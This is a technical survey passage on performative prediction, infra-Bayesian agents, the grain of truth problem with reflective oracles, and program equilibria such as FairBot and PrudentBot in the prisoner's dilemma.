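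In one of their examples, each person has a feature $x$ equal to 1 or −1, and the model predicts a success rate of $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The true rate is $\tfrac12+(\mu+\varepsilon\theta)x$, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Let $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$. Retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable value of 0.25. The model then predicts a 75 per cent success rate for people with $x=1$, and 75 per cent of them succeed. The optimal value, 1/3, gives a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the model then predicts 83 per cent for this group and only 77 per cent succeed. The error is lower because the exaggerated prediction makes the outcomes more predictable.

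Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Stable and optimal points are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so they are close together when the data respond weakly to the parameters.

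Without such conditions, a stable model may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 0 and 1, much as the agent in Damascus keeps changing its mind. Where stable models exist, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is even slightly above 1.

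*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids these obstacles by letting the learner pick at random among the models it has used. If an algorithm has ordinary regret $R$ over $T$ rounds, a random choice among its $T$ models is stable to within $R/T$ on average, however the population responds. The proof works because stability and ordinary regret both measure how much better another model would have done on the same data. Because this comparison keeps the data fixed, low ordinary regret does not guarantee an optimal mixture of models.

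The result does not fully carry over to agents whose policies also change the transitions between states. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that a learner can always reach a weaker, local form of stability, in which changing its choices in the states it visits brings no first-order gain. But the paper also gives an example where every mixture of policies does worse, by a fixed amount, than some policy that would visit other states more often. A guarantee against every alternative policy requires a limit on how much the agent's policy can change the transitions, and even then a gap can remain.

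Deployers usually want the optimum, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, but stable points are easier to find and certify. Perdomo and colleagues show that the loss that the optimum minimises can be non-convex even when the condition for retraining to converge holds, so standard methods may fail to find the optimum.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

An agent can take the environment's response into account by choosing among whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that picks, from a list of candidate policies, the one with the best worst-case value over a set of hypotheses, similar to the credal sets described earlier. Each hypothesis also includes an offset that records value from outcomes the agent now knows did not happen,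 which keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. With only one hypothesis in the set, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits.

In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box has an expected payoff of $10\alpha$ and taking both has an expected payoff of $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha>0.55$. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent chose the better policy above and below this threshold. It also found the optimal policies in both versions of Death in Damascus. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that compared whole policies using the same information would have done as well, so the result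 supports comparing whole policies more than it supports planning for the worst case.

Another test used two arms whose probability of giving a reward of 1 could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret against the better arm is at most 0.3 per step, compared with up to 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first. However, the Bayesian baselines were each certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

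The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent left the probability of being in a risky world unspecified. The baselines were Bayesian agents that either chose greedily or used Thompson sampling.

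| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
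| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls, in which its median regret of 39.6 means taking the worse arm 99 times. The agent had learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it because it might be a trap.

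All of these problems have a single state and a few hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues say that the agent's regret is still linear.

### Where the benchmarks disagree

| Notion | What the agent is compared with | Favoured choice in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifiability | The best action, given the response to the agent's present policy | Both boxes |
| Ordinary regret | The best single action, given the agent's actual history | Both boxes |
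| Performative stability | The best model for the data that the deployed model produces | Both boxes |
| Policy regret | The best single action, given the response to playing it from the start | One box |
| Performative optimality | The best model, each judged on the data it would itself produce | One box |
| Infra-Bayesian choice of policy | The best worst case, given the response to each policy | One box, if the predictor is accurate enough |

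All these comparisons of actions or models give the same result with and without a response when the environment ignores the agent's policy. Some also do so in particular cases where the environment does respond, such as Death in Damascus, where the ratifiable policy is optimal. The results differ when committing to a policy improves the response the agent gets, but breaking the commitment would give it an even higher reward once that response is fixed, as in Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between identical copies.

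The choice of benchmark partly depends on when someone makes the decision. In Newcomb's problem, a designer who accepts causal decision theory should still build an agent that takes one box if the predictor will examine the program later, because the choice of program then causes the prediction. An agent that can edit its own code has the same reason to make itself a one-boxer, but under causal decision theory that reason disappears once the prediction has been made.

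## Agents that must predict each other: the grain of truth problem

When two learners share an environment, each has to predict the other and act on that prediction, whereas in Newcomb's problem only the predictor has to do any predicting. If both learners already hold correct beliefs and play best responses to them, their policies form a Nash equilibrium. It is much less clear whether learners who start with vague or mistaken beliefs ever reach one.

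### When learning leads to equilibrium

The best-known positive result comes from Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. A fixed group of players repeats the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every action the others take (perfect monitoring). It starts with beliefs about the others' policies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs, discounting later rewards.

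Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution over the course of the game, given everyone's real policies, and let $\mu_i$ be the distribution that player $i$ expects. The theorem requires that no player rules out anything that could really happen:

$$\mu(E)>0\ \Longrightarrow\ \mu_i(E)>0\quad\text{for every event }E .$$

A player meets this condition if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the others' real policies. The conclusion is that for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1 there is a time after which play closely resembles that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching policy.

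The size of the grain affects only how long this takes, because a Bayesian's total prediction loss can exceed that of any hypothesis in its prior by only a limited amount. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that a player need not know the other players' payoffs or believe that those players are rational. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players reach, and a repeated game usually has many. For example, patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can be in equilibrium whether they cooperate forever or defect forever.

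### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

An agent can correctly predict what happens and still hold false beliefs about what would have happened under different actions. Kalai and Lehrer (1991), in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, define a subjective equilibrium as a situation in which each player's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs exactly predict the play that occurs. More data can then only strengthen the players' beliefs, including any false beliefs about actions not taken.

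Suppose Alice and Bob cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because each believes that a single defection would make the other defect forever. In fact both would forgive it. Their policies are not a Nash equilibrium, since either could gain by defecting now and then. But they behave the same way as two players who really would punish a defection forever, and those players' policies are a Nash equilibrium.

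Kalai and Lehrer show that under perfect monitoring, behaviour in a subjective equilibrium always approximates behaviour in some Nash equilibrium. They keep what happens on the path of play and change the policies off it, so that the others respond to a player's deviation as that player expected. This requires that everyone can see who deviated and that each player knows the payoff from deviating.

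The step fails when actions are hidden. Let Alice choose each day between staying at home, for a reward of 0.5, and going to a market, which pays 0.9 if Bob is there and nothing if he isn't. Bob does best by going every day whatever Alice does. Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he always goes and a 90 per cent chance that he never does. If she could see the market from home, she would notice him on the first day and join him on the second. If she can't, a single visit would settle the question. With $\gamma=0.9$, today's reward has a weight of 0.1 and everything later has a weight of 0.9, so the visit is worth

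$$0.1\times0.09+0.9\times(0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.5)=0.495 .$$

Staying at home is worth 0.5, so she stays there forever and loses 0.4 a day. Her prior contains a sizeable grain of truth and she is fully rational given her beliefs, yet she does not stay at home in any Nash equilibrium of this game. She would also stay at home if the rewards were hidden, so that she could see Bob at the market but had similar doubts about the reward for meeting him. Her beliefs resemble the dogmatic prior but are less extreme.

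### Why the best response leaves the class

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for players who believe the others' policies come from that class. A class containing only one Nash equilibrium is too small to be useful because it leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all policies doesn't work either, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every member a positive weight.

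*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies that solves this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $g_t$ be the policy that cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class contains $g_t$ for every $t$, and also $g_\infty$, which is never the first to defect.

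If both players cooperate, each gets 0.75, and if both defect, each gets 0.25. A lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. If Alice is 95 per cent sure that Bob follows $g_{10}$, and otherwise expects $g_\infty$, her best plan is to defect from step 9, which is the strategy $g_9$ and so is in the class. For every other prior over the class, the best plan is also in the class, so Bayesian players either cooperate forever or at some point both start defecting and never stop.

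This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob follows $g_{10}$ with probability 80 per cent and tit-for-tat with probability 20 per cent. Her best plan is to cooperate up to step 9, defect at step 10 as a precaution, and then return to cooperating if Bob cooperated at step 10, accepting one round of retaliation. This plan is not in the enlarged class, because the $g_t$ policies never return to cooperation and tit-for-tat never defects first. From step 9 onwards, its discounted total is about 3.82, against 3.72 for the best policy in the class.

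If we add Alice's plan to the class, Bob has to allow for an Alice who defects once and apologises, and his best response to that possibility may be missing too. Each addition can require another. Adding every computable policy doesn't end the process either, because a Bayesian who learns to predict all of them generally has to be more powerful than any of them. An online post, *fixed points in mortal population games*, compares this to a single embedded agent, which cannot hold a true hypothesis about an environment that contains the agent.

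### Impossibility results

For a long time, most of the general results were negative. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many repeated games no class of policies can have all of the following properties:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class is closed under simple changes to a policy, such as renaming the actions.
- For every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
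- Each player always has a nearly best response available in the class.

Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins 1 if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 if they differ. Suppose Alice's policy is deterministic. Swapping heads and tails in her policy gives Bob a policy that mismatches her every time. If she could learn to predict every policy in the class, including this one, she would start matching it, but it mismatches whatever she does. So she either fails to predict Bob or fails to respond well. The third condition rules out avoiding this conflict by filling the class with policies that randomise in ways no deterministic policy can imitate.

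*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* describes very simple games in which players almost never learn to predict each other, even roughly, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young (2001) add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each player's payoffs. A rational player in matching pennies has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. With random payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so both players act deterministically. Then either they cannot predict each other, or one of them fails to exploit a prediction.

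### Predicting the whole history at once

An agent could try to avoid the problem by using a single set of hypotheses for everything, including itself. Joint AIXI takes this approach, predicting its own actions along with its percepts. A single program in its mixture can generate both the actions and the percepts. If each hypothesis instead had to combine a program for the agent with an independent program for the environment, Joint AIXI would predict percepts essentially as ordinary AIXI does.

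After history $h$ and action $a$, joint AIXI gives program $\nu_i$, with prior weight $w_i$, the weight

$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)} .$$

Here $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability that the program assigns to the history so far, including the agent's own actions. A program can therefore gain weight in the agent's beliefs by predicting the agent's actions well. The agent treats its choices as evidence about its environment, as in evidential decision theory.

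However, joint AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose the actions in their test. In that test, joint AIXI may never learn that each percept copies the action.

The failure comes from a leak in the mixture. Some of its programs get stuck and print nothing more, so the probabilities $\xi(x\mid h)$ of the possible next symbols $x$ add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them:

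$$\hat\xi(x\mid h)=\frac{\xi(x\mid h)}{\sum_{x'}\xi(x'\mid h)} .$$

Because rescaling is enough to restore learning in deterministic computable environments, the original predictor's error must be that it keeps assigning substantial probability to the stream ending. Rescaling would not fix a predictor that kept assigning substantial probability to wrong copies. If the original predictor gives 0.50 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.49 to the stream ending, rescaling raises the probability of the correct percept to 0.98.

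Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation also works in environments that involve chance, though the question is open. An opponent who randomises is such an environment. They also mention another mixture, which weights programs only by how well they predict percepts given the actions. Its predictions are at most a constant factor worse than ordinary AIXI's, so it does learn the copying rule, but its hypotheses still don't include the agent's own policy.

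### Reflective oracles

The mismatch in computing power disappears if the agent and its hypotheses can all consult a reflective oracle, the device that self-reflective AIXI uses. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced it in 2015. A query $(T,x,p)$ asks whether program $T$, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$ when given input $x$. The oracle replies 1 for yes or 0 for no, and must satisfy

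$$\Pr[T(x)=1]>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{answer }1,\qquad \Pr[T(x)=0]>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{answer }0 .$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. It also has some freedom with programs that can run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle may treat it as outputting 1 with any probability from 0.3 to 0.5. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle must use the same probability in all its answers about that program.

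The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be false if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

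The proof that such an oracle exists generalises this example. It uses a table that lists, for each possible query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The table determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which tables are truthful. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that Nash equilibria exist, guarantees that some table is truthful about the behaviour it produces.

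An agent can use the oracle to choose its actions. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the values of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big)$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If $\alpha$ is better the answer is yes, and if $\beta$ is better it is no. When the two are tied, the oracle decides, and either choice is optimal. Ordinary computation can't do this reliably, because a program that calculates both values ever more precisely may never find out that they are equal.

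In matching pennies, let Alice show heads with probability $a$ and Bob with probability $b$. Heads is worth $b$ to Alice and tails is worth $1-b$, so her query is equivalent to asking whether $b>1/2$. Bob's is equivalent to asking whether $a<1/2$.

1. If $b>1/2$, Alice always shows heads, so $a=1$.
2. Bob then always shows tails, so $b=0$, which contradicts step 1.
3. If $b<1/2$, Alice always shows tails, so Bob always shows heads, which is also a contradiction.
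4. So $b=1/2$, and by the same reasoning $a=1/2$.

The only consistent oracle answers both queries by a fair coin toss, which gives the game's Nash equilibrium. Each player only asks which action is better, so the randomness comes from the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove more generally that every computable game with several players has a Nash equilibrium in policies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out.

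### Convergence in known games

That result applies to players who know each other's policies. For players who must learn them, the class consists of all policies that some program can carry out with access to a given reflective oracle. It contains every computable policy. It also contains a mixture that gives some weight to every policy in the class, and the best responses to that mixture, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

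No class of ordinary programs can do this, because one program could always print the bit to which the mixture assigns lower probability. The oracle still allows such a program, but if its weight in the mixture is $2^{-100}$, it can print the less likely bit fewer than 100 times on average. After that, the mixture assigns each bit a probability of exactly 1/2, and the program chooses its bit at random.

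Given this class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In any computable repeated game with known payoffs and perfect monitoring, Bayesian players who use this mixture as their belief about each opponent converge to $\varepsilon$-Nash play. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually show heads about half the time. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the theorem could apply, but Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class.

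The result avoids Nachbar's theorem because the class breaks his third condition. One policy that shows this uses a numbered list of all programs. At step $t$, it queries the oracle for what program $t$ would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so at some step it takes an action that this policy rules out.

Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because the class is countable and its payoffs are computable numbers, whereas a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost certainly not computable. When a program gets stuck, the oracle can also complete it in a way that makes two actions worth exactly the same to a player. The two theorems are therefore consistent, since they concern different games. Relying on exact ties for convergence is still a little uncomfortable, because no real player could distinguish a computable payoff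 from one with a tiny random amount added.

### Convergence in unknown games

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth no longer guarantees good play. Alice staying at home is a simple example. In games with traps, a Bayesian player may have good reason never to explore. Leike and colleagues therefore replaced Bayes-optimal players with ones that use Thompson sampling. In the market example, Alice would go out to meet Bob on about one random draw in ten.

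This needs a stronger form of the grain of truth. Each player's hypotheses now describe its whole environment, including the game and the other players, and the prior must give positive weight to the true hypothesis. The class must also contain the Thompson sampling policies. Wyeth and colleagues show that both requirements hold with an oracle that covers percepts as well as actions. The players then don't need to know whether there are other players or how many there are.

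For every computable game and every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that a given player's policy is an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1 over time. The theorem doesn't require the game to repeat or the players to see each other's actions. Like other guarantees of asymptotic optimality, though, it doesn't account for what a player has already lost by falling into a trap.

### What limit-computable means in practice

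Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so ordinary programs can approximate the policies in these theorems. They describe this as an anytime algorithm, meaning that one can stop it at any point and take a preliminary answer, which will be close to the correct one if the algorithm has run long enough.

The algorithm lists all possible queries. At level $k$ it considers tables that answer the first $k$ queries, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each program involved for $k$ steps, discards a table if the results contradict it, and tries to extend the tables that survive. At level 10 there are already about $10^{30}$ possible tables. A false table can also survive for a very long time before a slow program contradicts it, so nobody can tell when an answer has changed for the last time. The theorem shows that such players could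 exist as a limit of real programs, but the algorithm isn't a practical way to build one.

Even so, this is an improvement on AIXI, which is not limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they consider its main limitation serious. The approach still describes an agent with unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

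All the convergence theorems also assume that the players share one oracle, although many oracles are consistent. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, and each uses an oracle to predict the other. Both drive on the left under one truthful oracle and on the right under another. If Alice has the first oracle and Bob has the second, each plays a best response to a false prediction and they collide. Alice could learn from this mistake, since "always drive on the right" is a computable policy and so belongs to her class. But Bob's oracle may let him follow policies outside her class, in which case she no longer has a grain of truth.

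Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might suit people who share a culture, or the parts of a single mind. A single agent that predicts itself and its environment can use one oracle for both.

### Whether the problem is solved

Wyeth and colleagues write that they "solve the long-standing grain of truth problem". They do solve it as they define it, by constructing a class that contains all computable policies and the Bayes-optimal policies for every reasonable prior over the class. Kosoy and Pathak, who cite that work, say that finding "a general and natural class" remains an open problem despite the progress with reflective oracles.

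The two papers agree about what has been proved but state the problem differently. Kosoy and Pathak start from regret. They ask whether Alice and Bob can both have low regret when each assumes that the other's strategy lies in a class $H$. A strategy with low regret against everything in $H$ may not belong to $H$. When it does not, Alice's and Bob's strategies cannot both belong to $H$, so at least one of them faces an opponent whose strategy their hypotheses exclude.

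They do not define "natural" in that passage, but the standard for their own learners suggests what they find lacking. They call a learner efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and its regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ for some fixed $\alpha>0$. Requiring only sublinear regret would be too weak, because a slow learner could then qualify as efficient by delaying its calculations until enough rounds had passed. The players with a reflective oracle have no finite-time regret bound, and there is no bound on how long an approximation of their policies must run.

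The existence question seems settled for players who share an oracle, but how real learners could predict each other with a reasonable amount of computation seems to remain open. Even for players who share an oracle, some doubt remains about how natural the solution is. Every class built from a reflective oracle contains all the computable policies, but what else it contains depends on the oracle. For any probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes have anything in common beyond the computable policies, and how special reflective oracles are among the possible solutions.

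## Equilibria between agents that resemble or can read one another

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and its successors describe how learners approach a Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium assumes that an agent can change its policy without changing anyone else's. This assumption fails if another agent runs the same program, or reads the first agent's program and responds to it.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

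In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against what it knows to be an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But deterministic copies with the same input choose the same action, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

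*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport, who applied it in the 1960s to any two players who each know that the other is rational. Douglas Hofstadter later called it superrationality. Ken Binmore objected that a player also has to deal with opponents who reason differently, and should exploit those who play badly. An agent that cooperates with its copies therefore needs some way to recognise them.

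### Programs that read each other

One way is to let the agents read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), player $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i\big(p_1(p_2),\,p_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the submitted programs. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. The definition still holds the other player's program fixed, but that program can respond to the change by choosing a different action.

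The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If only one player submits it, it defects and the other player gets at most 1.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which shows that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. The players can sustain any outcome of independent strategies, including random ones, that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. In this game, that guarantee is 1. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 defects 40 per cent of the time, for example, they get 1.2 and 2.4 on average. Two programs can enforce this unequal outcome if each plays its part when the other's code is the agreed code and defects otherwise. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation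 possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that every Nash equilibrium in fixed actions carries over to the program game, with programs that ignore their input.

Checking for identical code is also fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. A player could list several acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out the list beforehand.

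A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise runs the simulation. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the chain of simulations has an average length of 20. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies that choice. An opponent that always defects gets 1.1 on average, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2.

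This program is easy to write, and it works against opponents whose code is hard to interpret. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes its limits. With three players, each simulation starts $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones on average, or 1.9 in this example, so the expected number of simulations grows exponentially. Even with two players, the method cannot enforce every outcome that the folk theorem allows.

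### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study programs that reason about their opponents without running them. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

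When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, the result behind the five-and-ten problem, determines which one occurs. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and $B$ the statement that the second does, and let $\Box$ again mean "has a proof".

1. From the two programs, one can prove $\Box B\to A$ and $\Box A\to B$.
2. So if $A$ and $B$ both have proofs, both are true.
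3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each, so $\Box(A\land B)\to(A\land B)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, "$A$ and $B$" has a proof.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first found this result. The theorem produces the better outcome here because a proof triggers cooperation. By the same argument, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects would always defect against a copy of itself.

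*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates two conditions for an equilibrium between FairBots. The first, that they cooperate with each other, follows from Löb's theorem. The second, that neither player gains by switching, holds because FairBot never cooperates with a player that defects against it, so a player facing FairBot can never get more than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation.

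The proof depends only on the programs' behavior, so the FairBots can have different authors, programming languages and even proof systems. FairBot also cooperates with Oesterheld's simulating program. If FairBot can prove that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the simulator then cooperates whether or not it runs the simulation. It follows, again by Löb's theorem, that FairBot can prove that the simulator cooperates.

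FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3. PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. This second proof needs a system slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that Peano arithmetic does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic cannot show this because it cannot prove its own consistency.

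| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against an identical copy | Against a copy with an added comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this general kind needs the test against a third program to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. They also looked for a best program of this kind and found several obstacles to defining one.

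Real programs cannot search all possible proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. Critch developed this case using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, in work published in its final form in 2019. If the limit is too low, both programs defect and lose the gains from cooperation, but neither exploits the other.

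### Rewriting the code after someone has read it

A program equilibrium requires the players to commit to their programs. Suppose two players exchange the code of their FairBots, and each FairBot proves that the other will cooperate. If one player can then replace its program with DefectBot, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players can replace their programs, the exchanged code no longer shows what either will do, and they are playing the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

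This problem comes from changes that the submitted code does not determine, such as those made by its owner, an intruder or radiation. An embedded agent can rarely rule these out. A program that rewrites itself does not necessarily cause the problem. If the submitted code contains an instruction to replace itself with DefectBot, its output is "defect", and an opponent's proof search takes this into account.

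FairBot requires certainty, so it would have to defect if its model of the opponent included any chance of such a change. A less strict program could accept some risk. If something replaces the opponent's program with DefectBot with probability $s$, cooperating earns $2(1-s)$ on average. Submitting DefectBot earns 1, because the opponent would read it and defect. Cooperation is therefore better as long as $s$ is below 1/2.

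An agent with a stable utility function can still be tempted to swap programs. Once the other player's choice is settled, defecting is better by that same utility function, at least under causal reasoning. The agent then no longer has its earlier reason to bind itself, as in Newcomb's problem.

### Agents that only suspect they are alike

Most agents cannot prove theorems about each other's code, but they may have reason to think they are similar. They might be instances of the same AI model, or have learned the same solution to similar tasks. Meulemans and colleagues model this suspicion by giving each agent beliefs about whole universes. A universe gives the probability of each action and each percept after any history, so it describes both the agent and its surroundings. As in joint AIXI, the agent treats its own actions as evidence about which universe it is in.

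Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, each defects with probability 0.9. Within each universe the two choices are independent. But if the agent cooperates, it is probably in the first universe, so the probability that the other player cooperates is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. If it defects, that probability is 0.18. Cooperating is then worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. An agent that ignored the evidence from its own action would put the probability at 0.5 in both cases and defect.

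This is evidential decision theory applied to a sequence of choices. Meulemans and colleagues call the policy an embedded best response. The agent's beliefs must give every finite history of actions and percepts a positive probability, a condition called a grain of uncertainty, so that the agent doesn't divide by zero when it considers an action.

Similarity can also improve predictions. Meulemans and colleagues measure it by how much likelier a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ are together than their separate probabilities imply:

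$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} .$$

Suppose the agent's policy has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other player has the same policy. The universe with two copies has a similarity of about 7.6 bits. This lowers the bound on the agent's total prediction loss in that universe from 19.9 bits to 12.3. Since these are upper bounds, the actual reduction may be smaller.

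### Subjective and embedded equilibria

A subjective embedded equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium in which each agent has uncontradicted beliefs about universes and plays an embedded best response. In the approximate version, an agent's probability for any future event may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$.

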